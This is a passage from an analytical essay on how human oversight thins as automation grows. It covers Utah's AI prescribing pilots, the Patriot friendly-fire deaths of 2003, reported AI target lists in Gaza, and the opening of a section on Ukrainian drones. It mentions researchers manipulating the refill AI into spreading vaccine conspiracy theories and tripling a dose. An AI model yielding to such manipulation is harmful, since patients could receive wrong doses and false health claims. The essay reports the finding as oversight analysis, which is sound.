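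The 91% is well below the figure of more than 99% that Utah officials had previously given for how often the software matched doctors, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). Doctronic's proposal cites a study, co-written by its founders, in which the AI's treatment plans agreed with clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. But the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinicians' in only 81% of those cases, and the study did not test renewals. The high agreement on treatment plans was therefore poor evidence of how well the AI would handle renewals, which is a reason to keep physicians checking them at the start.

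In March, security researchers announced that they had tricked the system behind the refill service into spreading vaccine conspiracy theories and tripling a patient's prescribed dose, Axios reports. The state's office acknowledged that an outside test had found vulnerabilities but said that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. That is plausible, since the service is not allowed to change doses and checks them against an outside record. It is less reassuring about patients who try to deceive the software. Once prior approval ends, a pharmacist will be the only person in a position to notice the deception before the patient gets the drug.

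### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on physicians' licences, learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that at every refill a clinician must reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and check for side effects and interactions, and that patients who go without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Members had told the office's director in March that the company was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

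The state refused to suspend the pilot a day later. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician still approved every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. This answers the request for an immediate suspension but not the underlying objection, because the pilot is meant to test whether physician approval can end.

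Doctronic's better reply is that the board's description of a refill is an ideal. Its proposal states that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If a busy practice approves a pharmacy's request in seconds, a program that asks about side effects every time could be an improvement, even if it makes mistakes. Utah officials took a similar approach in the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, when they considered whether Doctronic should have access to patients' full health records. They weighed the advantages against the information that prescribers routinely have when they renew. The decisive comparison would be to give the same requests to Doctronic and to ordinary practices and count the errors of each, but nobody seems to have done this.

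The other argument for the pilot is access. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's 29 counties lack primary care physicians in at least some areas. A patient who can't get a renewal may stop taking the drug. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said that 125,000 Americans die preventably each year because they don't take medicines as prescribed. Forgetfulness, cost and side effects must account for many of those deaths, so easier renewals could prevent only a fraction of them. At three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefits and had scheduled most measurements of them for later stages.

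### From renewals to first prescriptions

Nolla's app diagnoses acne and chooses the drug itself, whereas a clinician has already done both when Doctronic renews a prescription. An adult patient scans their face and spends 10 to 15 minutes answering questions about their health. The app scores the acne from clear to severe, chooses from eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. It must refuse or refer patients who are pregnant, are breastfeeding or have severe acne, and it can't prescribe tablets.

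The risks are low by design. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicines about $50 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical visit to a dermatologist. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, argues that dermatologists' time is better spent on melanoma than on basic acne. English hospitals make the same argument about capacity for DERM, but a mistake in the Utah pilot is much less likely to be fatal.

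John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, still objects. He told the Los Angeles Times that an AI practising medicine on its own should have to meet the same high standards as people, and that he doubts it can.

Nolla claims that clinicians approve the AI's prescriptions in over 97% of cases and make only minor adjustments to the rest, according to Digital Trends. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* gives the company's figure as over 96%, from internal tests. Approval is an easier test than independent agreement, which would require the clinician to choose a treatment before seeing the app's choice.

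### What 100 cases can establish

Suppose the two physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions. If the true rate of serious errors is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^100. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* = 2.95%, so even with a clean record, the true rate could be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. The "rule of three" approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases.

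| Cases checked with no serious error | Upper bound on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3.0% |
| 250 (one medication group at Doctronic) | 1.2% |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two stages as originally planned) | 0.24% |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound. But if the app makes a serious error once in 500 prescriptions, it has an 82% chance of making none in the first 100, and would make about ten in the next 5,000.

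Later sampling would reveal the problem slowly. If the app wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month, it would make two of these errors on average, and a 10% sample would include at least one of them in only about one month in five. These figures assume that physicians recognise every error they see and that the first patients resemble later ones. The first 100 patients might include few people with dark skin, as DERM's studies did.

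Fadul says that Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If outsiders could confirm that none of them contained a serious error, those cases would be much stronger statistical evidence than the 100 live patients. The live stage is still useful because it shows whether real patients photograph themselves properly and answer truthfully.

For pilots of this type, Utah's office also requires, "across hundreds of cases", at least 95% agreement between the AI and physicians and no case in which the software missed a condition that should have made it stop. A first stage of 100 patients seems unlikely to meet that requirement unless each patient produces several cases. A score of 95 out of 100 could also occur with a true disagreement rate of about 10%. Doctronic's 91% would have failed this test, although it comes from a different task. Doctronic's published agreement lists how often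 the AI and physicians agree as a benchmark but gives no number.

### UpDoc and the FDA's guidance on decision support

The FDA cleared UpDoc in 2026 to adjust patients' insulin doses within bounds that a physician has set. Insulin is far more dangerous than acne cream, since too much can cause a fatal fall in blood sugar, but with UpDoc a physician still decides how far each patient's dose can move. If a physician starts someone on 20 units a day and allows a range of 10 to 40, the software can raise the dose to 26 without the physician's approval, but not to 42. The range has the usual weakness of a preset limit, since 30 units might be too much on a day when the patient hardly eats. Utah's pilots also limit what the software may prescribe, but the limits are the same for everyone, and eventually no physician will consider most patients individually.

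UpDoc and eye-screening software went through federal review. Utah's pilots instead rely on state exemptions, which cannot waive federal law. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains which programs are not regulated as medical devices. Among other conditions, the program must support a health professional, must not analyse medical images, and must let the professional independently review the basis of its advice so that they need not rely primarily on it. The revision is also more permissive toward programs that offer a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

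Doctronic might meet the review condition while a physician approves each renewal, but not once renewals go straight to the pharmacy. Nolla's app analyses photographs of patients' skin, so it seems to fall outside the exemption from the start. Still, the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's refill programme, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review had earlier reported that the agency considered the matter outside its remit.

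Even where the guidance applies, it requires only that a professional be able to review the reasons, so nominal review satisfies it.

### Whether poor results bring full review back

In Nolla's pilot, a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach must be reported to the regulators within 24 hours and immediately returns the app to full physician review. Physicians must also examine every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement. A gradual fall in agreement from 97% to 90% would not automatically restore full review, because the rule covers only individual serious events.

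Doctronic's published agreement does not appear to contain any such rule. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. The office says a missed benchmark stops the pilot from advancing, but that does not restore prior approval for a group of drugs that has already lost it. Officials could still order that approval restored, since they can modify the pilot or threaten to end it.

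Utah's plan fits the definition of a staged reduction better than the English use of DERM, for which no national body has set the number of second reads. The stages were public before physicians withdrew, and moving Doctronic to its second stage requires the office's approval. Outside pressure also led the state to strengthen the arrangement. The licensing board now has a working group that sees new proposals. Nolla met the board before its pilot began, and a physician the board chose oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. Under Doctronic's agreement, by contrast, the company's own physicians handle cases patients or pharmacists escalate.

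The expansion from one pilot to the next is less clearly planned than the pilots themselves. Utah went from renewals to first prescriptions in ten months. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that in October the state also approved August AI's refill service, which covers about 148 drugs. Fadul hopes to extend Nolla's app to patients as young as 13, and the company is exploring birth control. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warned of this "scope creep" in a commentary on Doctronic, because a product that has already won acceptance may face less scrutiny when its maker changes it.

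So far each new company has needed its own agreement, and later agreements have been stricter in some respects than the first. Doctronic's initial term ended in October 2026, and Utah does not appear to have announced an extension or said that any group of drugs has moved to the second stage. The stages therefore show that a state can plan to withdraw review gradually, but there are no public results yet from renewals issued without a physician's prior approval.

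## Patriot missile defence: automatic firing and the friendly-fire deaths of 2003

Missile defence crews have far less time to act than a physician reading a refill request, which can wait a day. A short-range ballistic missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers about 60 kilometres in a minute, and the crew must detect it, identify it and launch an interceptor before it arrives. Engineers therefore automated these decisions in the 1970s, decades before software cleared patients or picked shares.

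Early missile defence also suited automation because there was little else to hit. Safeguard, the first US system to enter service against ballistic missiles, had to stop Soviet nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Few other kinds of object could appear on its radar there, and a mistaken shot would have mattered little in a nuclear war. Once a person gave permission to begin, the computer ran the battle. Navies had a similar shortage of time against missiles that skim the sea, so the Phalanx gun and the Aegis combat system on US warships can also fire without a separate order for each shot.

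### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is a mobile system with a radar, a control van and several launchers. The US Army introduced it in 1984, originally to shoot down aircraft. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the system works and how the Army came to rely on it. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Army air defence systems for more than 35 years.

In semi-automatic mode, which is level 5 on the levels-of-automation scale, the computer tracks and classifies objects but launches a missile only after an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, which is level 6, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight, but automatic mode gives them few chances to influence which targets the software chooses.

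One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's firing logic came from Safeguard. Patriot covers lower and much busier airspace than Safeguard did, with friendly aircraft among the enemy aircraft and missiles. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the logic was too "brittle" for this airspace because it handled unusual or ambiguous objects poorly. In its first guidance, the Army told units not to use the automatic mode.

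In the Gulf War of 1991, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds. The Army had upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which came too fast for operators to control each step of an engagement. Patriot hit no friendly aircraft, although there were anecdotal reports of close calls. The Army came out of the war with great confidence in the automatic mode, but critics such as Ted Postol of MIT disputed how well Patriot had performed.

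### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight towards them. The British board of inquiry found the criteria too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the known threat from Iraq (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004).

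The battery then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, to which a friendly aircraft's equipment should reply automatically, but got no answer. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power, and the cockpit may not have displayed a warning. The battery was checking for encrypted replies, known as Mode 4, but had not loaded the codes for the simpler Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. As a result, the crew had little idea of what else was in the air.

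The Patriot crew fired, and the missile killed both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators concluded the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed the rules.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The British board put it at about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But a crew that believes a missile is about to hit them has a strong reason not to wait.

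The board's published summary does not include the firing mode. Someone would have either approved the shot, if the system was in semi-automatic mode, or failed to stop it, if it was in automatic mode. In both cases, nearly everything the crew knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to be checking.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. This safeguard was meant to let people check a target again before firing, but it failed within ten days.

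Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back from a mission over Iraq. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home he had described avoiding US Patriots as one of his main concerns. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the military's account. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. A second battery, closer to the front, then detected what it took to be a missile heading for its own position, and each report made the others seem more reliable.

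*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) adds details from unnamed sources. Riggs was a television reporter who had been embedded with the second battery's battalion before the shooting. The battery's screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery. An officer at the command centre told the battery to bring its launchers to ready, and the system launched two interceptors. The crew could have opened a display showing whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors had launched before anyone checked.

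According to the military, the command centre ordered the launch. Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare for a launch, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. If so, nobody decided to fire. Hawley also thinks the supposed missile was a false track caused by radar interference. The interceptor searched for a target with its own seeker and found White's jet nearby. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so the electronic record cannot settle the matter.

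An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair hindsight. The military later announced that it would not discipline anyone.

### Two wrong shots in eleven

US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the nine missiles killed coalition troops or caused damage.

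The number of friendly aircraft helps to explain the two mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine Iraqi missiles. A system that wrongly fired on one sortie in 20,000 would make about two mistakes over that many sorties. If it also fired at all nine missiles, 18% of its engagements would be against friendly aircraft, even though it had treated 99.995% of sorties correctly. With only a few dozen friendly sorties, the same system would almost certainly have made no such mistake. Firing logic suited to the nearly empty sky above the atmosphere could therefore be dangerous over Iraq even if it was just as accurate there.

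### Hawley's argument about nominal control

Hawley argues that Patriot's crews had only nominal control. After 1991 the Army reduced their training and experience, just as their job was changing from operating a weapon to supervising one. The Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. They qualified by completing set routines, which Army investigators criticised as "rote drills". Tests had already shown that the software misclassified objects, but these findings did not reach the training courses.

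Crews also had to stay alert through long periods when nothing happened. The general in charge of the Army's air defence centre described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. It can still meet a formal requirement for "positive human control", because officials require little more than a person at the console. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons contains a similar requirement.

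In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned about relying on the automatic mode, and he returned to the subject for an Army research institute in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994). He therefore has some stake in being right, but he also blames his own profession. He reviewed two decades of Army human-factors reports on Patriot and found that they had not discussed the problem. The British board and the Defense Science Board support part of his case, since they too found that the Army trained crews to trust the system.

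Hawley's two accounts differ on whether control was lost gradually. In 2007 he wrote that control had shifted from operators to software "by degrees" over 25 years, as the Army added more automation. In 2017 he called the automatic mode a discontinuity and dated the new era to 1991, when crews first switched it on against a Scud. The accounts are compatible. The switch to automatic mode was a single step taken in wartime. Drift followed over the next 12 years, as crews became less able to supervise the system while human control was still required.

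### Could a better crew have saved the aircraft?

The alternative explanation, which fits the Tornado case well, is that the technology failed and left the crews little chance. The British board concluded that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the shot, however little training the crew had. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" and that many exercises had already exposed the problem. A more expert crew might have waited for the track to change, but it would still have had no IFF reply, no data link to headquarters and perhaps only seconds to decide.

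The technical explanation is weaker for the F/A-18. If the track was false, a working IFF reply from White's jet would probably not have cleared the track. Crews with the same equipment also avoided the mistake. Riggs reports that a battery about 100 miles to the south received orders to fire at the other jet in White's formation, which had also appeared as a missile. Its officers had more time because they were farther back, and they held fire while they examined the flight data.

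The next day, the battery that had killed White saw 15 supposed missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not shoot. The software had presumably not changed overnight, so the officers' restraint supports Hawley's emphasis on trust. Distrust is also risky, though, because one of the 15 could have been a real missile.

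The soldiers in this battery knew the system could be wrong, so Hawley's picture of unquestioning trust is also too simple for them. They had seen false missile tracks in Kuwait before the invasion, and Riggs watched a contractor's employee run into their battalion's command post shouting "Don't shoot!" to save a Navy F/A-18. But according to Riggs's sources, the track on 2 April did not look like any of the false ones they had seen. A Patriot unit in Jordan had run into similar problems, and the Army had not passed on what it learned.

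Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" for the loss of the Tornado (Caplin (2004)). McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, likewise argues that investigations should not stop at the operator's error, because the system's design and the organisation's culture shape what operators do. Technical faults made both aircraft vulnerable, and the crews were a weak last defence for the reasons Hawley gives.

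### What changed after 2003

After the second shooting, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This restored prior approval in a single step. It also risked leaving troops undefended, because a ballistic missile might land before the Air Force gave permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at defended areas, so the new rule was never tested during the war. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

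Other changes were more limited. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, repairs to Mode 4 and safe return corridors for aircraft. The Army developed new software and a larger battalion fire centre, so that two people in a van would no longer decide alone whether to fire. But in the Army's 2006 tests of both, friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. His team nevertheless came under heavy pressure to support releasing the software.

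Training now includes situations like those of 2003, and instructors teach crews to question the system's classifications. By 2017, however, courses were not much longer, and soldiers still left the job before becoming fully proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in software tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that Tornado cockpits warn of every kind of IFF failure and that each aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off. NATO forces have since adopted a newer encrypted system, Mode 5. Friendly fire also remains a problem at sea. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from a nearby US carrier in December 2024, and that investigators pointed to rushed training and failed equipment.

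Oversight returned most clearly in the share of shots that people approved, the timing of approval and the power to stop a launch.

| Measure | Automatic mode early in the war | After the Air Force's order |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions reviewed | No shot needed individual approval | Every shot needed approval |
| Timing of review | Veto before launch or in flight | Approval before launch |
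| Time per decision | Seconds, or about a minute | No more time available |
| Independence | Crew relied mainly on Patriot's classification | Someone outside the unit decided, possibly using the same radar data |
| Power to stop | Someone had to intervene in time | No launch without permission |

Independence improved only partly, and the time available to the operator still depends on the missile. To give the operator one more minute against a missile flying at three times the speed of sound, the system would have to detect it about 60 kilometres farther away.

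## Target lists in Gaza: approval that took seconds

One of the Israeli intelligence officers who approved targets in Gaza in late 2023 says he spent about 20 seconds on each person. The officers rarely had to decide that fast, because a strike on a suspected militant's house could usually wait until the next day. Patriot crews had only seconds because a missile might be about to hit them. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) says its rules require a proper examination of every target.

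The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 240 hostages. Israel then bombed Gaza much faster than in earlier wars. By the army's count it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. In 2021 it had struck 1,500 in 11 days, or about 136 a day, according to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*.

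### What Gospel and Lavender do

Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, points analysts to buildings and other structures that may have a military use. The IDF (2024) says Gospel combines data from separate databases and that the army first used it in an operation in 2021. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told an Israeli newspaper that the army once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 its new AI-based system produced 100 a day.

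Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call that relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. They said the software learned patterns from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to either group's military wing.

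A 2021 book that Abraham attributes to the commander of Unit 8200, the army's electronic intelligence unit, explains how to build such a system but doesn't name Lavender. Signs that could raise a person's score include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. Many civilians also show these signs, especially in a war, when people lose their phones or give them to relatives.

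### How a threshold turns scores into a list

Someone chooses a threshold score, and the software lists everyone above it. In an invented example, an area has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 20,000 belong to an armed group.

| Threshold | Members listed | Non-members listed | Total | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 12,000 (60% of members) | 980 (0.1% of non-members) | 12,980 | 8% |
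| 80 | 16,000 (80%) | 9,800 (1%) | 25,800 | 38% |
| 70 | 18,000 (90%) | 29,400 (3%) | 47,400 | 62% |

At a threshold of 80, the software wrongly lists only one non-member in 100, but non-members outnumber members by 49 to 1, so 9,800 of them end up on the list. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 adds 12,820 people, and 69% of those are non-members. So the error rate at one threshold is a poor guide to the error rate at a lower one.

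The officers said the threshold used in practice varied. On days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", said a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. At its longest, the list contained 37,000 people. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers.

### What the officers described

In earlier wars, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer had to cross-check evidence of the person's rank, find his address and establish when he was there. The Guardian, which received the same six accounts before publication, reported that a legal adviser also signed off on such targets (*‘The machine did it coldly’*, 2024, reprinted by the AI Incident Database). After 7 October, the officers said, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a potential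 target, whatever his rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members before the war, so it did not know who most of them were.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and judged that 90% had links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone. The sample was large enough for its purpose. If staff checked 300 people and found 270 correct, the true figure was probably between 87% and 93%. The more serious problem is that the army knowingly accepted about one wrong name in ten. Utah's office, by comparison, asks for at least 95% agreement with physicians in its prescribing pilots. The 90% result also applied only to the threshold and definition in use when staff drew the sample.

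The longest list may have been less than 90% accurate. If it was 90% accurate, about 33,300 of the 37,000 people on it were militants. The Guardian reported prewar US and Israeli estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 members in Hamas's military wing. Islamic Jihad's members could make up the difference. Otherwise, either the army was using a broader definition of a militant or the list contained more mistakes than the sample suggested.

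The officers said the remaining check on a suspected junior militant was to confirm that the target was a man, since neither group has women in its military wing. They could do this by listening to the person's voice. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The most common mistake he described occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, which the voice check could not detect.

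Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked listed people and alerted an officer when they entered their family homes. The air force often bombed those homes at night with the family inside. Two officers said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the early weeks. It reportedly allowed more than 100 for some senior commanders. B. said the limit for junior militants was 15 in the first week, fell to five and later rose again.

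The officers disagreed about how long this lasted. One said the army bombed junior militants on a large scale only in the first week or two. That is hard to reconcile with the army's general approval of Lavender's lists, which came after about two weeks. Another officer said the army began tracking everyone on the lists only some weeks into the war. Sources told Abraham that by April 2024 the army had stopped generating junior targets in bulk, partly because of American pressure. Most of Gaza's people had also left their homes by then, so the army's records of where they lived were less useful.

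### The army's denial

The IDF calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that helps analysts connect existing intelligence, and says that appearing in it is not enough to make someone a target. It says an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander then decides whether to strike. According to the IDF, the commander must weigh the expected civilian harm for each strike and cannot apply a general allowance to a category of people. In its statement to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

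A 2023 lecture by an army officer is hard to reconcile with that last denial. The officer, identified as "Colonel Yoav", led Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described software that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and that it had used the system in 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. Abraham obtained footage and slides of the lecture. Colonel Yoav did not name Lavender in the passages Abraham quotes, and he stressed that people made the decisions.

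| Question | The army and its senior officers | Unnamed officers |
|---|---|---|
| Does software propose structures? | Yes, since 2021 | Yes |
| Does software score people? | The army denies it, but Colonel Yoav described a ranking and a threshold | Yes, from 1 to 100 |
| Does a person approve each target? | Yes: an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander | Yes, but often as a formality |
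| How long does the check take? | No figure | About 20 seconds for a junior militant, according to one officer |
| How often is the software wrong? | No figure | About 10% of the time |
| How many civilian deaths are allowed? | Commanders assess each strike separately | 15 or 20 for a junior militant in the early weeks, with changes over time |

Some of the disagreement may arise because the army mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. Both could be correct if staff ignored the procedures under pressure. But the officers also said the army itself dropped the requirement to check and set general limits on civilian deaths, and the army denies both claims.

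B. is the only source for the 20-second figure. The Guardian also quotes it, but its report relied on the same six people, so it does not independently confirm the figure. Records of how long analysts kept each file open could confirm or refute it, but the army does not appear to have published any.

### What later work has added

In May 2024 researchers for Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* found operational data that the army had apparently posted online by mistake. The data is documentary evidence that the army used software to track evacuation and predict civilian harm in particular areas, but it does not show how officers reviewed Lavender's lists.

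Legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a legal analysis of Lavender in June 2026. They argue that its use systematically violates international humanitarian law, according to the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). In the German version, *Automatisierte Todeslisten*, Woodcock says the army describes Lavender as an advanced system for finding and targeting fighters, which differs from the IDF's published description. Their account of the score and threshold closely matches Abraham's, so the analysis seems to add more about the law than about what officers did.

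Soldiers also describe the army's methods in *Naza*, a documentary that won a special jury prize at the Venice film festival in September 2026. Abraham directed it with Rachel Szor, so it adds to his earlier reporting but is not an independent test of it. The IDF updated its account on 19 October 2026. It still rejected the central claims and gave no review times or error rates.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. Turkey's state broadcaster summarised the investigation in a strongly partisan article, *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (TRT Haber). According to that article, the army recorded everyone it killed from the software's lists as a terrorist, and by August 2026 it had examined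 only about 150 cases from tens of thousands of strikes. If that is right, the army had little chance of discovering its mistakes. English hospitals face a milder form of this problem with DERM, because nobody routinely re-examines the patients it clears.

### Time and independence on the five measures

If the officers' account is accurate, this is a clear case of nominal review. A person still approved every target before the strike, so the share of decisions reviewed and the timing of review did not change. But approval, which had required a lengthy investigation, now took about 20 seconds. Review also became less independent, because officers no longer had to look at the evidence behind a score. The voice check was independent of Lavender, but it tested only whether the person was a man, not whether he was a militant.

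Officers could presumably still reject a name, but they had little information to base a rejection on. The limit on civilian deaths had more effect. When it fell to five, B. said, officers could not bomb a house with the whole family at home. Like the limits at Citigroup, this preset limit stopped actions that human approval had let through. But it did not correct the list itself. If Lavender wrongly listed a man who lived with four relatives, a strike on his home would still fall within the limit of five.

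The limit also seems to have replaced some case-by-case judgement. An official who had worked on earlier operations told +972 Magazine that commanders had approved a strike expected to kill five civilians only if a senior Hamas commander lived at the target. Under the newer practice, officers could attack any target if the expected civilian deaths were within the current limit. Sarah Harrison, a former US Defense Department lawyer, told the Guardian that a fixed number for a whole category of targets cannot make every strike in it proportionate.

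Whether oversight fell gradually depends partly on whose account is right. If the army dropped the requirement to check Lavender's choices about two weeks into the war, most of the loss came from a single decision. If the written rules stayed the same, as the IDF maintains, and officers stopped following them, the loss was gradual. B.'s account has elements of both, since he said staff checked the software's results at first and "at some point" came to rely on them. Lowering the threshold on slow days then made the same brief check less adequate, because more of the names were likely to be wrong.

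### Permissive orders as the rival explanation

Much of the change may have come from the army's orders rather than its software. The army struck 2,687 targets in the first five days, or about 537 a day, before it had given general approval to Lavender's lists. It classed half of them as "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. On 9 October its spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". Omer Tishler, chief of staff of the air force, confirmed that it no longer fired small warning strikes at roofs "where there is an enemy". The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked up to 20 civilian deaths.

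TRT Haber also relays a claim that two days into the war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the army had hit 1,500 targets and not 5,000. When he was told that those were the approved targets, he reportedly replied that he did not care about targets and wanted buildings flattened. If he said this, commanders had a strong reason to weaken review, whatever software they used.

The army probably could not have kept up this pace against named people through orders alone. According to intelligence sources, when the air force was striking 100 to 200 targets a day, it ran out of worthwhile ones after three weeks in 2014 and after 10 days in 2021. An order to attack every junior militant would have been hard to carry out because the army did not know who most of them were. The order made tens of thousands of people potential targets, and the software supplied names and addresses quickly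 enough for the army to act on it.

Defenders of the software argue that Israel had no time for anything slower. The opinion article *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza* (Neustein, 2026) calls its use inevitable. According to the summary in Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟*, Neustein argues that the hostages and foreign pressure to shorten the war forced Israel to work quickly, and that relying only on human checks might have made attacks less precise. She adds that human analysts also make mistakes and have biases. B. made a similar point when he said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

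These are reasonable arguments for using software to rank intelligence, but they are a weaker defence of a 20-second check. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour per name, 100 officers working 12 hours a day would have needed about a month. That delay would have had military disadvantages, and an hour might still have been too short to verify some people. But the targeting division had hundreds of staff, so a longer check would probably have been possible if commanders had accepted fewer strikes per day. Instead, B. said, commanders shouted at officers to bring them more targets.

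## Drones in Ukraine: autonomy where the radio link fails

Unlike the officers who approved targets in Gaza, who could have taken longer over each one, a drone pilot in Ukraine may be unable to keep watching a target until the strike because the drone has lost its radio link. Jamming, which drowns out the pilot's signal with a stronger one, is a main reason the Russian and Ukrainian armies have both installed software that lets drones finish an attack without the pilot.

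### How jamming cuts out the pilot

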